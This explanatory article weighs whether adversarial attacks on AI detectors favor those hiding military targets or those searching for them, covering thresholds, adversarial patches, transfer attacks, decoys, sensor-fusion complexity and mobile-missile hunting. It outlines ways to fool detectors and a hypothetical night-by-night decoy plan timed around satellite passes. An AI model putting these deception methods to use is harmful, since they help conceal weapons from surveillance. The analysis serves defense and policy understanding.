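# Do adversarial attacks on machine perception favor hiders or finders?

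## Hiding, finding and what it means to fool a detector

Machine perception is the use of trained models to interpret what cameras, radars, microphones and other sensors record. Much of it is search. Armies run models over drone and satellite pictures to find vehicles and missile launchers, and police forces run them over street video to find faces. Treaty inspectors also have more satellite imagery to search than their staff can review.

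Most of these searches involve a hider, who doesn't want the target found and either conceals it or surrounds it with fakes. The finder is the party searching. In an adversarial attack on perception, the hider tries to make the finder's model err by controlling what reaches it. The practice predates modern AI. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. Models pick objects out of clutter faster than people can, but people can fool them. Military planners now treat the contest between hiders and finders as a basic one. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) lists hiding versus finding among its four, and the Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* sums up AI's near-term use in war as "find and fool".

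### From an image to a report

A detector is a model that indicates whether and where a certain kind of object is present in sensor data. Engineers train it on many images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects that matter. Given a new image, the detector returns its own boxes, each with a label ("truck") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It usually returns far too many boxes, most with scores near zero.

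So somebody has to pick a threshold, the score at which a box counts as a report. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out that researchers normally evaluate a detector across a range of thresholds, while anyone who deploys a detector must choose a single threshold.

The detector can then make two kinds of error. It can fail to report a real target, which is a miss or false negative, or report a target that isn't there, which is a false alarm or false positive. No threshold prevents both errors when a real target scores lower than a lookalike. For example, a truck in haze may score lower than a truck-shaped shed, so a threshold low enough to detect the truck would also cause a false alarm on the shed.

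Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, measured the exchange on 4,306 test images, some with fire or smoke and some without. Here is what a small, widely used detector called YOLOv8n did at different settings:

| Threshold | Fire or smoke images missed | Clean images that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% |
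| Set to miss about 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% |

False alarms rise faster as misses become rarer. Cutting misses from 17.3% to 4.3% added less than two percentage points of false alarms, but cutting the final few points of misses added almost seven. In an extreme case from *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), one modern detector searching orchard photographs with its threshold set at 0.05 found 97% of the apples, but only 22% of its boxes were right.

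The scores in Sandireddy are not probabilities and do not carry over between models. At the same threshold of 0.5, a second detector missed 8.4% of the fires and smoke plumes, about half as many as the first. Some of the missed images scored exactly zero because the detector had drawn no box on them, so lowering the threshold would not recover them. A hider who can push a target's score down to zero will therefore go undetected whatever threshold the finder chooses.

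### Ways to spoil a search

A hider can try to cause either misses or false alarms. Concealment, such as paint, netting or a printed pattern, is meant to cause misses by keeping a real target's score under the threshold. Decoys, such as inflatable tanks, are fake objects or signals that the hider wants the finder to report as real, which would be a false alarm. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues make the same distinction between stealth and deception in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report for the US military. They say a flood of false positives occupies the people who must check each report, at least until the finder gives up on the AI system.

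A successful concealment leaves no trace in the detector's output, because a list with a launcher missing looks like a list from a place with one launcher fewer. A successful decoy adds an entry that somebody can go and check. Each tactic also helps the other by leading the finder to change the detection threshold. A finder who suspects concealment will lower the threshold and report more decoys. One who is getting too many decoys will raise it and miss real targets with middling scores.

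An adversarial example is an input computed or designed to make a model err. The best-known early case is a toy turtle that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed for *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They computed its shell coloring so that an image classifier would label it a rifle from almost any angle. Of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, the classifier labeled 82 "rifle", gave 16 some other wrong label and got 2 right. It recognized a turtle printed without the special coloring every time. They also colored a baseball to pass for an espresso, and the classifier mislabeled it that way in 59 of 100 photographs.

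The turtle is a miss for anyone searching for turtles and a false alarm for anyone searching for rifles. It is weaker evidence about real searches than its fame suggests. Athalye and colleagues had full access to the classifier's internals, and a classifier is easier to fool than a detector because it gives one label to a whole picture. A detector examines many overlapping regions at different scales, and an attacker has to fool it in all of them, which is why NIST rates detectors as the harder target.

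Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the target model, including its design and training data. Few real hiders know that much, and researchers use the assumption mainly to study the worst case. A black-box attack assumes no access to the model's internals, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Many attacks fall between the two.

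Transfer makes an attack possible without access to the detector. The hider trains or downloads a stand-in model, computes the attack on it, and hopes the attack also works on the real detector. It often does, apparently because models trained on the same task learn similar boundaries between kinds of objects.

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern, computed from a model, that disrupts detection of whatever carries it. Spoofing means feeding a sensor false signals, such as radar echoes or laser returns from objects that are not there. An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs with knowledge of the finder's defense.

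A hider doesn't need to compute anything to fool a detector. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, three US Army researchers writing for the Modern War Institute, give the example of an army that learns its enemy's detector was trained only on tanks in desert camouflage, and repaints its own in woodland colors. They say that evading a model requires, at minimum, control over its inputs, and anyone who can repaint a vehicle has some. Criminals also seem to rely on simple methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fake login pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that the model had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign of the optimization methods common in the academic literature.

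### Test sets and the open world

Most of the impressive accuracy figures for detectors come from closed tests, in which developers train a detector on part of a collection of images and test it on the rest. The result is a fair estimate of how the detector will do on more images from the same source. Researchers call the conditions outside the test the open world, where inputs are not limited to known kinds and an opponent may choose them.

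A detector's accuracy can drop even without an opponent. This can happen when inputs are "out of distribution", meaning unlike anything in the training data, and a new camera angle can be enough to make them so. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 versions of detectors on photographs of surface landmines. The familiar test images came from Italy, like the training images, and the unfamiliar ones came from the United States, with different slopes, viewpoints and distances. On a standard accuracy score where 1 is perfect, the best detector on familiar images reached 0.908 and the best on unfamiliar images reached 0.799. These were different detectors, so a buyer who relied on the familiar images would have chosen the wrong one for the new conditions. The paper also cites an earlier mine detector whose accuracy fell from 99.3% on partly familiar test images to 71.5%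 on images its developers had completely withheld.

The US Air Force had a worse experience with an experimental program for recognizing missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, the program worked well on data from a sensor at a slanting angle. On data from another sensor, almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence stayed at about 90%. Military Times dates the episode to 2021.

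This kind of failure seems to favor the hider. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that unfamiliar conditions hurt a detector mainly by causing misses, and that a threshold tuned on familiar data does not guarantee any particular miss rate once conditions change. If that holds generally, an object that merely looks unusual tends to escape detection.

An opponent also makes a detector less accurate by choosing the input. Suppose a detector catches 99 of every 100 ways people normally cross a field. A closed test will correctly show 99% accuracy. But a hider who knows the hundredth way will use it every time, and against that hider the accuracy is zero. The test averages over inputs that nobody chose to fool the detector, so it doesn't measure how the detector performs on the worst input a hider can produce.

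Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts the standard example. Engineers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a person-detector on a squad of US Marines walking around. On the seventh day, they asked the Marines to try to reach the sensor undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two shuffled up under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The detector caught none of the eight Marines.

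The story is secondhand, told by a DARPA official to the analyst Paul Scharre, who put it in a book. Scharre cautioned that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023, let alone now. A detector trained only on one squad walking is easy to fool. Still, the episode shows that people with no technical knowledge of a model can find its blind spots quickly if they are free to try things. It also hints at a limit for hiders, since a trick that fools a detector, such as somersaulting, may be impractical for an advancing army.

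### When the target is rare

A good accuracy figure can also mislead when there is no strange input or opponent. Suppose a finder cuts satellite imagery of a region into 100,000 tiles, 10 of which contain a missile launcher. The detector flags 95% of the tiles with a launcher and only 1% of those without one.

- True reports: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000
- Share of reports that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

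Even without any attempt at deception, more than 99 reports in 100 are wrong. Finding every launcher would barely help, because only 10 of the 1,010 reports, about 1%, would be real. The false-alarm rate matters much more. For half the reports to be real, it would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

Real searches look much like this. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes a search of about 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China containing 16 known sites. In closed tests, the detector had recognized 99% of missile sites and rejected more than 99% of other places. In the search, it produced 354 candidates, which included all 16 sites and 338 errors, so 4.5% of the candidates were real.

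They then added detectors for the parts of a site, such as launch pads and missile vehicles, and combined the results. One combination kept all 16 sites and cut the errors to 39. Another cut the errors to 11 but lost a site, so this stage involved the same trade-off as setting the threshold.

A list that is mostly wrong can still be very useful. In an earlier study of the same area, people reviewed roughly 2,100 candidates in about 42 minutes, some 81 times faster than searching the imagery by eye. The base rate alone therefore doesn't give the hider the advantage, but it does affect what a decoy can achieve. Ten fakes would change almost nothing on a list of 1,000 crude false alarms. If they were good enough to survive the later filtering and reach a list with 15 real sites and 11 errors, they would nearly double the errors and be the hardest to dismiss at a glance.

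### What "favors" can mean

Whether adversarial attacks favor hiders or finders is several questions in one, and people who disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

The simplest measure of which side has the advantage is success rate, or how often the hider's method works against the finder's detector. Most laboratory papers report this number. Another measure is cost. A decoy that fools the finder one time in ten may still favor the hider if it costs almost nothing and the finder must fly a drone to check each one. The last measure is duration. A pattern that hides a truck from nine cameras in ten helps little if the finder can photograph it and have a retrained detector running four days later, unless the war ends before then. These measures can easily favor different sides. For example, a hider's methods may have a high success rate but stop working soon after the finder sees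 them.

One of the main views is that AI favors hiders, because models are easy to fool. Another is that it favors finders, because few tricks work in real conditions and against several sensors at once. A third is that it favors neither for long, because each side adapts to the other.

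## The case that AI favors hiders

For decades, American commanders expected computers to help whoever was searching. Admiral Bill Owens expected commanders to see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". General Ronald Fogleman, head of the US Air Force, said in 1996 that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to track and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That period has ended without this becoming possible, and some analysts now expect AI to make hiding easier instead.

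Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has done the most to develop the argument that AI favors hiders. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote that AI's value to hiders could match or exceed its value to finders. Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023, paperback 2025) extended the argument to nuclear weapons, and Burdette et al. applied it to war in general. Geist co-wrote that last report with six others, so the three works are closer to one argument developed over time than to independent findings. The argument rests mostly on theory and history, with little experimental evidence.

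### What each side knows

The argument starts from the hider's knowledge of its own forces. An army knows where its launchers are, how they look on radar and how their crews usually drive. Geist and Blumenthal say it can use this information to build a full model of its forces and plan deceptions with it. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's book, adds that a country worried about its missiles can simulate the attack it fears and test countermeasures. The attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will meet. Whether hiders know more overall is disputed, since they may know little about the finder's detectors.

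The finder must train its detector on what it has observed. There may be few pictures of an enemy's newest launcher, and the enemy partly controls which ones exist. The hider can also contaminate the data. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that an army could add signs of AI fakery to its genuine radio traffic, so that a tool for spotting fakes would throw out real messages.

A made-up example shows why that would work. A hider has 10 launchers and 40 decoys. The finder has a test for fakes that 90% of launchers pass, along with 10% of decoys. Nine launchers and four decoys pass, so 69% of what passes is real. The hider then improves its decoys and makes its launchers look more like fakes, until half of each pass. Now five launchers and 20 decoys pass, so only 20% of what passes is real, which is no better than the finder would do by picking at random.

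More data doesn't necessarily fix this. The finder needs a theory of which reports are bad in order to discount them, and Lin points out that any data used to build the theory could be bad too. In a 2023 radio interview carried by KBIA, Geist said nobody can make up for missing knowledge "just by buying a bigger computer". The idea has spread beyond RAND. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco (2026) describes corrupting an opponent's data as a military strategy that the rise of AI analysis has made possible.

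### Cheap fakes and automated planning

Geist and Blumenthal argue that armies don't already rely heavily on hiding, despite its advantages, partly because people have planned deceptions haphazardly. Even the British planners who persuaded Germany in the Second World War to expect the invasion of France at Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy worked rather like students preparing a hoax. Commanders also hesitate to divert resources from attacks to deception, especially because a deception that the enemy sees through is worse than none.

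AI could lower the cost of making fakes. The 2019 article relied on generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fakes, a second tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves in response to the other. Geist and Blumenthal thought the method could produce realistic sensor signatures of military targets as well as faces. They were also interested in a computer-generated picture that looks like a furnished room at first glance but contains no recognizable object. If an army could arrange decoys and signals to have this effect, neither models nor human analysts could interpret the scene.

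Generative models have improved enormously since then. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes the rapid development and use of generative AI to fake messages, voices and electronic signals. Fooling a satellite that the enemy controls is harder than making a fake file, because the hider must put a physical object in front of it, such as an inflatable launcher or a transmitter, and generative AI doesn't make rubber or fuel cheaper. This premise is therefore strongest for radio traffic and online material, where the fake can reach the finder as a signal or a file.

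The last premise is that software can plan deceptions as a constrained optimization problem, choosing the plan that scores best on some measure within fixed limits. The measure might be how many places the enemy must treat as possible launcher sites. The limits would include the number of decoys, crews and trucks, the available roads, and the hours of darkness.

### The fog-of-war machine

Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner that worsens the enemy's information a "fog of war machine". According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a summary of Burdette et al., such a machine would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, move troops during gaps in satellite coverage, generate fake radio traffic, and reveal some real forces when that would add to the confusion.

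Suppose the army with 10 launchers and 40 decoys expects satellites overhead at 22:00 and 04:00. Its night might go like this:

- **18:00.** The software takes in launcher positions, road conditions, crews and the satellite timetable. It tries thousands of plans against a stand-in for the enemy's detectors and picks the one that leaves the most plausible launcher sites.
- **21:00.** Crews set up decoys at a dozen sites, in time for the first satellite to photograph them.
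- **22:15.** With the satellite gone, the real launchers move.
- **01:00.** Transmitters at the decoy sites exchange fake radio messages. The real crews stay silent.
- **04:00.** Two real launchers stand in the open at a site where the enemy has previously found decoys. If the enemy dismisses them as fakes, they are safe there. If it attacks them, it has to reconsider every other site it has dismissed.
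- **05:00.** The software looks at where the enemy has sent its drones and starts planning the next night.

This plan needs hours between satellite passes, enough trucks, crews who follow instructions exactly, and a stand-in detector that behaves somewhat like the enemy's.

The machine can succeed by leaving the enemy with several explanations that fit the evidence about equally well, without making anything invisible. Geist calls this "engineered multistability", according to Karadeniz's 2025 review in the journal *Insight Turkey*, also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. Geist also calls the approach "Anti-WOPR", after the military supercomputer in the film *WarGames*, because a state would work on defeating the enemy's all-seeing computer instead of building its own.

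### Why matching sightings is hard

The most unusual part of Geist's argument is computational. A finder that detects trucks with several sensors must also work out which radar echo, which box on a camera image and which radio signal came from the same truck. Engineers call this data association. A mistake can lead the finder to record a truck that doesn't exist or to treat two trucks as one.

*An Approximate Dynamic Programming Framework for Occlusion-Robust Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) describes the tracking problem as layers of points, one for each video frame. Layers can also stand for different sensors. A solution groups the points so that each group has one point from every layer and no point belongs to two groups. Each possible group has a score for how well its points fit together, and the finder wants the solution with the best total score.

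Take two trucks and three sensors. The radar reports R1 and R2, the camera C1 and C2, and a radio receiver F1 and F2. The finder scores how badly each pair of reports disagrees, for instance by the distance between their estimated positions, and adds up the scores. Lower is better. There are four ways to group the reports, with these illustrative scores:

| Grouping | Radar and camera | Radar and radio | Camera and radio | Total |
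|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-C1-F1 and R2-C2-F2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| R1-C1-F2 and R2-C2-F1 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| R1-C2-F1 and R2-C1-F2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| R1-C2-F2 and R2-C1-F1 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 28 |

The finder has to consider all three sensors together. If it matches the radar to the camera first and then adds the radio, it will choose the first match with a 2 over the one with a 4, because lower is better. That leads to one of the first two rows and a total of 16. The best answer has a total of 8 and starts from the worse match between radar and camera.

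With *n* objects and *s* sensors, the number of possible groupings is (*n*!)^(*s*−1), where *n*! means *n* × (*n*−1) × … × 1. With three sensors, there are about 13 trillion groupings for 10 objects and about 6 × 10³⁶ for 20.

With two sensors and 20 objects, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, yet standard methods find the best one quickly without listing them all. The problem becomes hard when a third sensor is added. *Design, Evaluation and Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) explains that matching two sets takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube, while matching three or more sets is NP-hard.

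A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving every case of it would also solve every problem in a large class called NP, which includes many scheduling and routing puzzles. Decades of work have not produced such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Matching can also become NP-hard for a single sensor as scans accumulate. *Multi-Scan Implementation of the Trajectory Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filter* (2019) notes that this happens with two or more scans, because the tracker must also connect them to the tracks it already has.

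Geist concludes from results like these that computers cannot be relied on to lift the fog of war, however powerful they become. As Lin explains Geist's reasoning, each new sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield but adds to the work of combining the data, and that work grows faster than computing power can. Geist compares the problem to a bureaucracy in which signing one form can require another, so approval may take centuries however hard the clerks work.

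Finders therefore have to use approximations, which sometimes give wrong answers. Geist and Blumenthal think a fog-of-war machine could learn to cause those errors. They add that some analysts consider the usual fusion methods unsound, so even perfect data might not lead to the right answer.

### Does the hardness help hiders?

The NP-hardness result helps hiders less than the term suggests. It means that no known method is fast on every case, but it doesn't show how hard the usual case is. Lin raises this objection in an otherwise admiring review, and says a designer who understands the battlefield well may be able to show that the worst cases won't arise.

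Distance alone makes many cases easy. Suppose the 20 objects are in 10 pairs, each many kilometers from the next. A truck in the north can't be the truck in the south, so the finder can treat each pair separately. That leaves 10 problems with four groupings each, or 40 groupings to check instead of 6 × 10³⁶. A hider can make the problem harder by crowding real vehicles and decoys together, but that also gives the enemy a concentrated target to bomb.

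Approximations also work better than the argument implies. A common one is Lagrangian relaxation, in which the tracker temporarily drops some of the rules, such as the rule that each radio report belongs to only one truck, to leave an easy two-sensor problem. The tracker solves it, adds a penalty wherever the answer breaks a dropped rule, and repeats. *On Communication-Efficient Multisensor Track Association via Measurement Transformation* (2023) gives the worst-case work for one such method as proportional to (*L*−1)*CN*³, where *L* is the number of sensors, *N* the number of tracks and *C* the range of the scores. By that formula, going from three sensors to four adds 50% to the work, and doubling the number of tracks multiplies it by eight, which is growth a large military computer can handle.

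The method also shows how good its answer is. The best possible score can't be lower than the relaxed problem's score, since extra rules never improve a score, or higher than that of any legal grouping already found. If the relaxed problem scores 7.8 and the best legal grouping so far scores 8, the finder knows that its grouping is within about 3% of the best. A wide gap would suggest that the case is difficult.

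These methods are established enough that the software company MathWorks includes a version in a MATLAB toolbox, which *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (2025) used for its experiments. In *Multi-Scan Multi-Sensor Multi-Object State Estimation* (2022), Moratuwage, Vo and colleagues instead used random sampling to search for good matches across many sensors and scans. But they tested it on simulated data, which doesn't show how it would perform against an enemy trying to confuse it.

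Hiders can try to violate the assumptions that a tracker's guarantees depend on. According to the 2012 work on heuristics, no efficient method can guarantee an answer within any fixed factor of the best for three or more sets with arbitrary scores. Guarantees therefore need assumptions, for example about how scores relate to distance, and Lin warns that they fail when the assumptions are wrong. If the tracker assumes that vehicles don't jump between places, for instance, a spoofed signal can make one appear to jump.

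But the hider also has to search an astronomical number of combinations to choose sites, routes, timings and radio scripts for 50 real and fake launchers, and planning problems of this kind are often NP-hard too. The hider can settle for a good plan instead of the best one, just as the finder can settle for a good match. To create a worst case for the finder, though, the hider needs to know roughly how the finder's software works. The hider's advantage may be time, since it can plan all day for a deception that the finder must see through in minutes.

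The premise about bad data holds up much better than the one about computing. A perfect solution to the matching problem gives the best explanation of the reports, which isn't necessarily the true one. Suppose the third row of the table is correct, but the hider fakes radio signals that cut the first row's total from 16 to 7. Even a computer with unlimited power would then wrongly pick the first row. This kind of deception would still work if someone found a fast method for every NP-hard problem.

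The computational premise supports only a narrower claim, that no finder is guaranteed a complete and correct picture in every situation. This limit matters a great deal to a country planning to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear missiles at once, because missing one launcher could be catastrophic, but much less to a drone crew looking for the next truck to hit.

### Limits and objections

Geist and Blumenthal predict a "deception-dominant" world, in which countries can no longer judge whether attack or defense has the upper hand. They don't expect better deception to consistently favor defenders, since attackers hide too. Nor do they say it makes anyone safe. It may lead an attacker to strike the wrong place, but it gives no protection from the strikes that land. Hiders would be uncertain as well, and Geist and Blumenthal quote the strategist Paul Bracken's remark that it is hard to prove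 a deception will really work. That gives a commander good reason not to stake an army on one.

Geist also thinks careful checking can defeat some deceptions. When the KBIA interviewer asked whether a third party could trick the United States and Russia into a nuclear war, he said this remains "pretty difficult" for now, partly because of how governments confirm that an attack is under way.

Recent evidence fits the argument but does little to prove it. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (Singer, 2025) cites Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and blew up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. The raid showed that satellites and AI had not made surprise impossible. But neither people nor models can see a drone inside a trailer, so the raid is weak evidence about whether AI helped the hider. In *AI-enabled deception threatens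 future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026), US officials say that the information environment has become less transparent and that AI will make it worse. The officials have relevant experience, but their forecast comes without measurements.

Reviewers object more to the book's reach than to its thesis. Karadeniz says it gives little attention to non-Western thinking or to regions such as South Asia and the Middle East, and offers no specific policies for arms control or crisis management. The regional gap affects the argument because a fog-of-war machine needs decoys, transmitters and good data about one's own forces, and a poorer state may not have enough of these. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts Geist's view with fears that superintelligent AI could make a disarming strike possible,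 and sides with neither. She argues that "military AI" covers too many different tools to have one effect. The same technology could help a state draw better inferences about its enemy if the underlying data is reliable.

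## The case that AI favors finders

People on the finders' side believe, roughly, that the American commanders of the 1990s who expected to see everything on the battlefield may have been right, but too early. Like Geist, they argue mostly about nuclear missiles, but they start from the sensors. Cameras and radars have become cheap enough to watch large areas continuously, and software can now analyze their data before the target moves.

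### Missiles that survived by hiding

The best-known version of this argument is *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the American political scientists Lieber and Press. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. For most of the nuclear age, a country could protect its missiles by putting them in reinforced silos or moving them around. Lieber and Press argue that computers have undermined both methods.

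More accurate missiles have made silos less protective. Lieber and Press estimate in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of their article, that a warhead launched from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. If so, an attack would very likely destroy a missile at a known location, and a country's remaining protection is to keep the location secret.

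Iraq hid its launchers well enough during the 1991 Gulf War to fire some 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, despite what the Atlantic Council calls intense efforts to find the launchers. Lieber and Press think the United States would be better at finding launchers now, with improved radar satellites, drones, sensors left on the ground and much faster data processing. They add that hiding has failed before, since at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

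As a worked example, Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's road network and analyzed how much of it remote sensors could cover, because a missile truck that stays on roads can only be in a limited number of places. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, calls this analysis impressive but points to a footnote where Lieber and Press admit that the results don't apply directly to much bigger countries like Russia and China. Ludvik thinks readers could easily overestimate how exposed mobile launchers are.

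Some arithmetic shows why frequent looks matter so much. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher, which then drives off at 40 kilometers an hour. By the next look, it could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time elapsed:

| Time between looks | Distance the launcher can drive | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 160 km | about 80,000 km² |
| 48 minutes | 32 km | about 3,200 km² |
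| 7 minutes | 4.7 km | about 70 km² |

The search area grows with the square of the time between looks, so a finder who looks five times as often cuts it to a twenty-fifth. Roads make all three areas smaller, but looking five times as often still shrinks the search area by far more than a factor of five.

These intervals are realistic, at least on paper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that the company Planet had 21 SkySat satellites that could photograph a place six times a day on average, or every four hours. Planet planned to increase this to 30 times a day, or every 48 minutes. In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated an average response time of seven minutes for a proposed fleet of 21 large radar satellites.

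### From more pictures to more finds

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get about 30% of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. Satellite cameras could have seen all four bases at the same time for less than 1% of the year. They conclude that even continuous optical coverage shouldn't pose a significant threat to nuclear forces.

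The finders' case depends on radar, which works at night and through cloud. The main kind is synthetic aperture radar, which uses the satellite's movement to imitate a much larger antenna and produce a sharp image. A 21-satellite system proposed in 2007 would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given place only 20–40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, at about $1 billion for each additional one. By 2024, the Finnish company ICEYE was building small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of these could watch the earth's surface persistently.

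The price comparison overstates the advantage of small satellites, though. Each one can image only about a hundredth as much area per orbit as one of the large satellites in the 2007 proposal, so matching a single large satellite on area would take about 100 small ones. They would cost $500 million to $1 billion, or 50 to 100 percent of the old price. A large fleet mainly lets the finder look more often at the places it cares about.

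A person or a machine also has to examine the pictures in time. In Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), which covered Lieber and Press's work, the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis doubted that the United States could combine so much data reliably and get it to the right people fast enough to act. "The data is huge," Lewis said, "and that's just one of the challenges."

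The finders' answer to Lewis is that AI speeds up the search. When analysts looked for missile sites in southeastern China, a list of candidates from an AI detector cut the time they spent looking from about 57 hours to 42 minutes. For fixed sites, this mainly saves labor, since an air-defense site will usually still be there two days later. But a launcher truck could be on the other side of the country by then, so hunting mobile missiles may be impossible without AI. The 42 minutes is an optimistic guide to how long that hunt would take, because a truck is much harder to recognize than a missile site.

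Governments are acting as if this is plausible. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (FPRI, 2020), by the strategist Paul Bracken, describes the United States, China and Russia using the hunt as an "exemplar" for bringing AI and data analysis into their targeting. South Korea planned to spend $27.86 billion from 2020 to 2024 on capabilities to find, strike and intercept North Korean missiles, up from $7.12 billion in its plan for 2016 to 2020. Bowers and Hiim, who report these figures in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (2021), think the program could help deter an attack. But they call its ability to destroy the North's arsenal "far from assured" and say North Korea is already redesigning its forces to survive.

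Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear policy researcher, argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) that current scholarship implicitly assumes crews will operate their missiles badly, and that simple changes in how they operate would keep the missiles safe. MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, similarly found that radar satellites are vulnerable to countermeasures that are cheap or already available.

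Fetter and Sankaran give an example of a countermeasure that better image recognition wouldn't defeat. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union had a program to put an intercontinental missile and its launcher inside a vehicle that looked exactly like a common semi-truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Hundreds of thousands of ordinary semi-trucks used Soviet highways. Even the best detector couldn't tell the disguised launcher from an ordinary truck if the images showed no difference between them. A finder with persistent coverage could instead follow every truck that left a missile base, but this method would fail if it lost track of even one.

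### The RAND study of fooling military AI

Even with enough pictures, a finder has to worry that the hider will fool the models analyzing them. Zhang and colleagues studied this threat in 2022 and concluded that the academic literature exaggerates it. They also work at RAND, so RAND has produced major statements of both cases.

In their scenario, set in the near future, the US military is trying to find one valuable enemy asset. The military has optical cameras, synthetic aperture radar and receivers that intercept communications. People can examine only a small share of the data these collect, so AI systems analyze all of it. Another program combines the detections, and people check whatever it reports. The enemy knows about the AI and tries to make it miss the asset.

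Zhang and colleagues excluded hacking because an enemy who had broken into the network could do more damage than altering a few pixels would. The hider therefore has to change what physically reaches the sensors, for example with paint, reflectors or altered radio signals. Academic papers often skip this step by feeding the altered image straight into the model.

The hider also needs to know a good deal about the model or build a convincing stand-in. Its pattern has to work at distances and angles that the finder chooses, and a pattern that fools a camera won't fool a radar. If the finder discovers the trick, engineers can retrain the model on it, so the hider may be able to use it only once. The study's own drone flights over a jeep carrying printed patches suggested that concealment is difficult. Zhang and colleagues failed to reproduce some published attacks, and suspected that researchers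 had cherry-picked their examples.

They also argue that hiders usually have easier options. Plain static harmed a voice-identification model more than a sophisticated computed attack did. With radar, a hider who can transmit convincing false echoes can also fool human analysts, and so has no reason to settle for fooling only the AI.

This is a good argument against worrying about adversarial patches, but a much weaker argument that AI favors finders. A hider can still hide with static, netting or a garage. If these ordinary methods work better, the study has shown that hiders don't need adversarial patches, but it hasn't shown that finders win.

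The scenario also starts after the hider's best chance has passed. Zhang and colleagues assume that at least one of the three kinds of sensor has picked up the asset in some form, so the study excludes launchers that stay in tunnels. It also excludes decoys, and the team left deception for future work because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference.

Some of the experiments were small even for 2022. The one on how much a hider needs to know used a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time on pictures 32 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues warn that success rates vary from model to model, and recommend repeating such tests on the models the military uses. In the drone flights, however, they gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detector, so ignorance of the model can't explain why patches failed there.

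The fake login pages that NIST described in 2025 support the point about ordinary methods. The exact success rates are less useful now because they come from particular 2022 models. The argument about distance should remain valid longer, because a camera too far away to resolve a pattern can't pass it on to any model.

The RAND study's omission of decoys matters more now than it did when the study was done. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to produce decoy radio transmissions that finders would struggle to tell from real ones. The study provides no evidence that this kind of attack is impractical, so it can't support the broader claim that deceiving military AI is impractical.

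### Drones over Ukraine

The battlefield in Ukraine already looks somewhat transparent, which supports the case for finders. By 2025, both armies kept small drones over the front for much of the day and night. A drone was likely to quickly spot any vehicle crossing open ground near the front, and another often attacked it soon afterward. Large armored columns became rare. Infantry moved in twos and threes, sometimes on motorcycles, and crews strung nets over supply roads. Soldiers could still hide in cellars and tree lines, or wait for fog, but hiding while moving had become very difficult.

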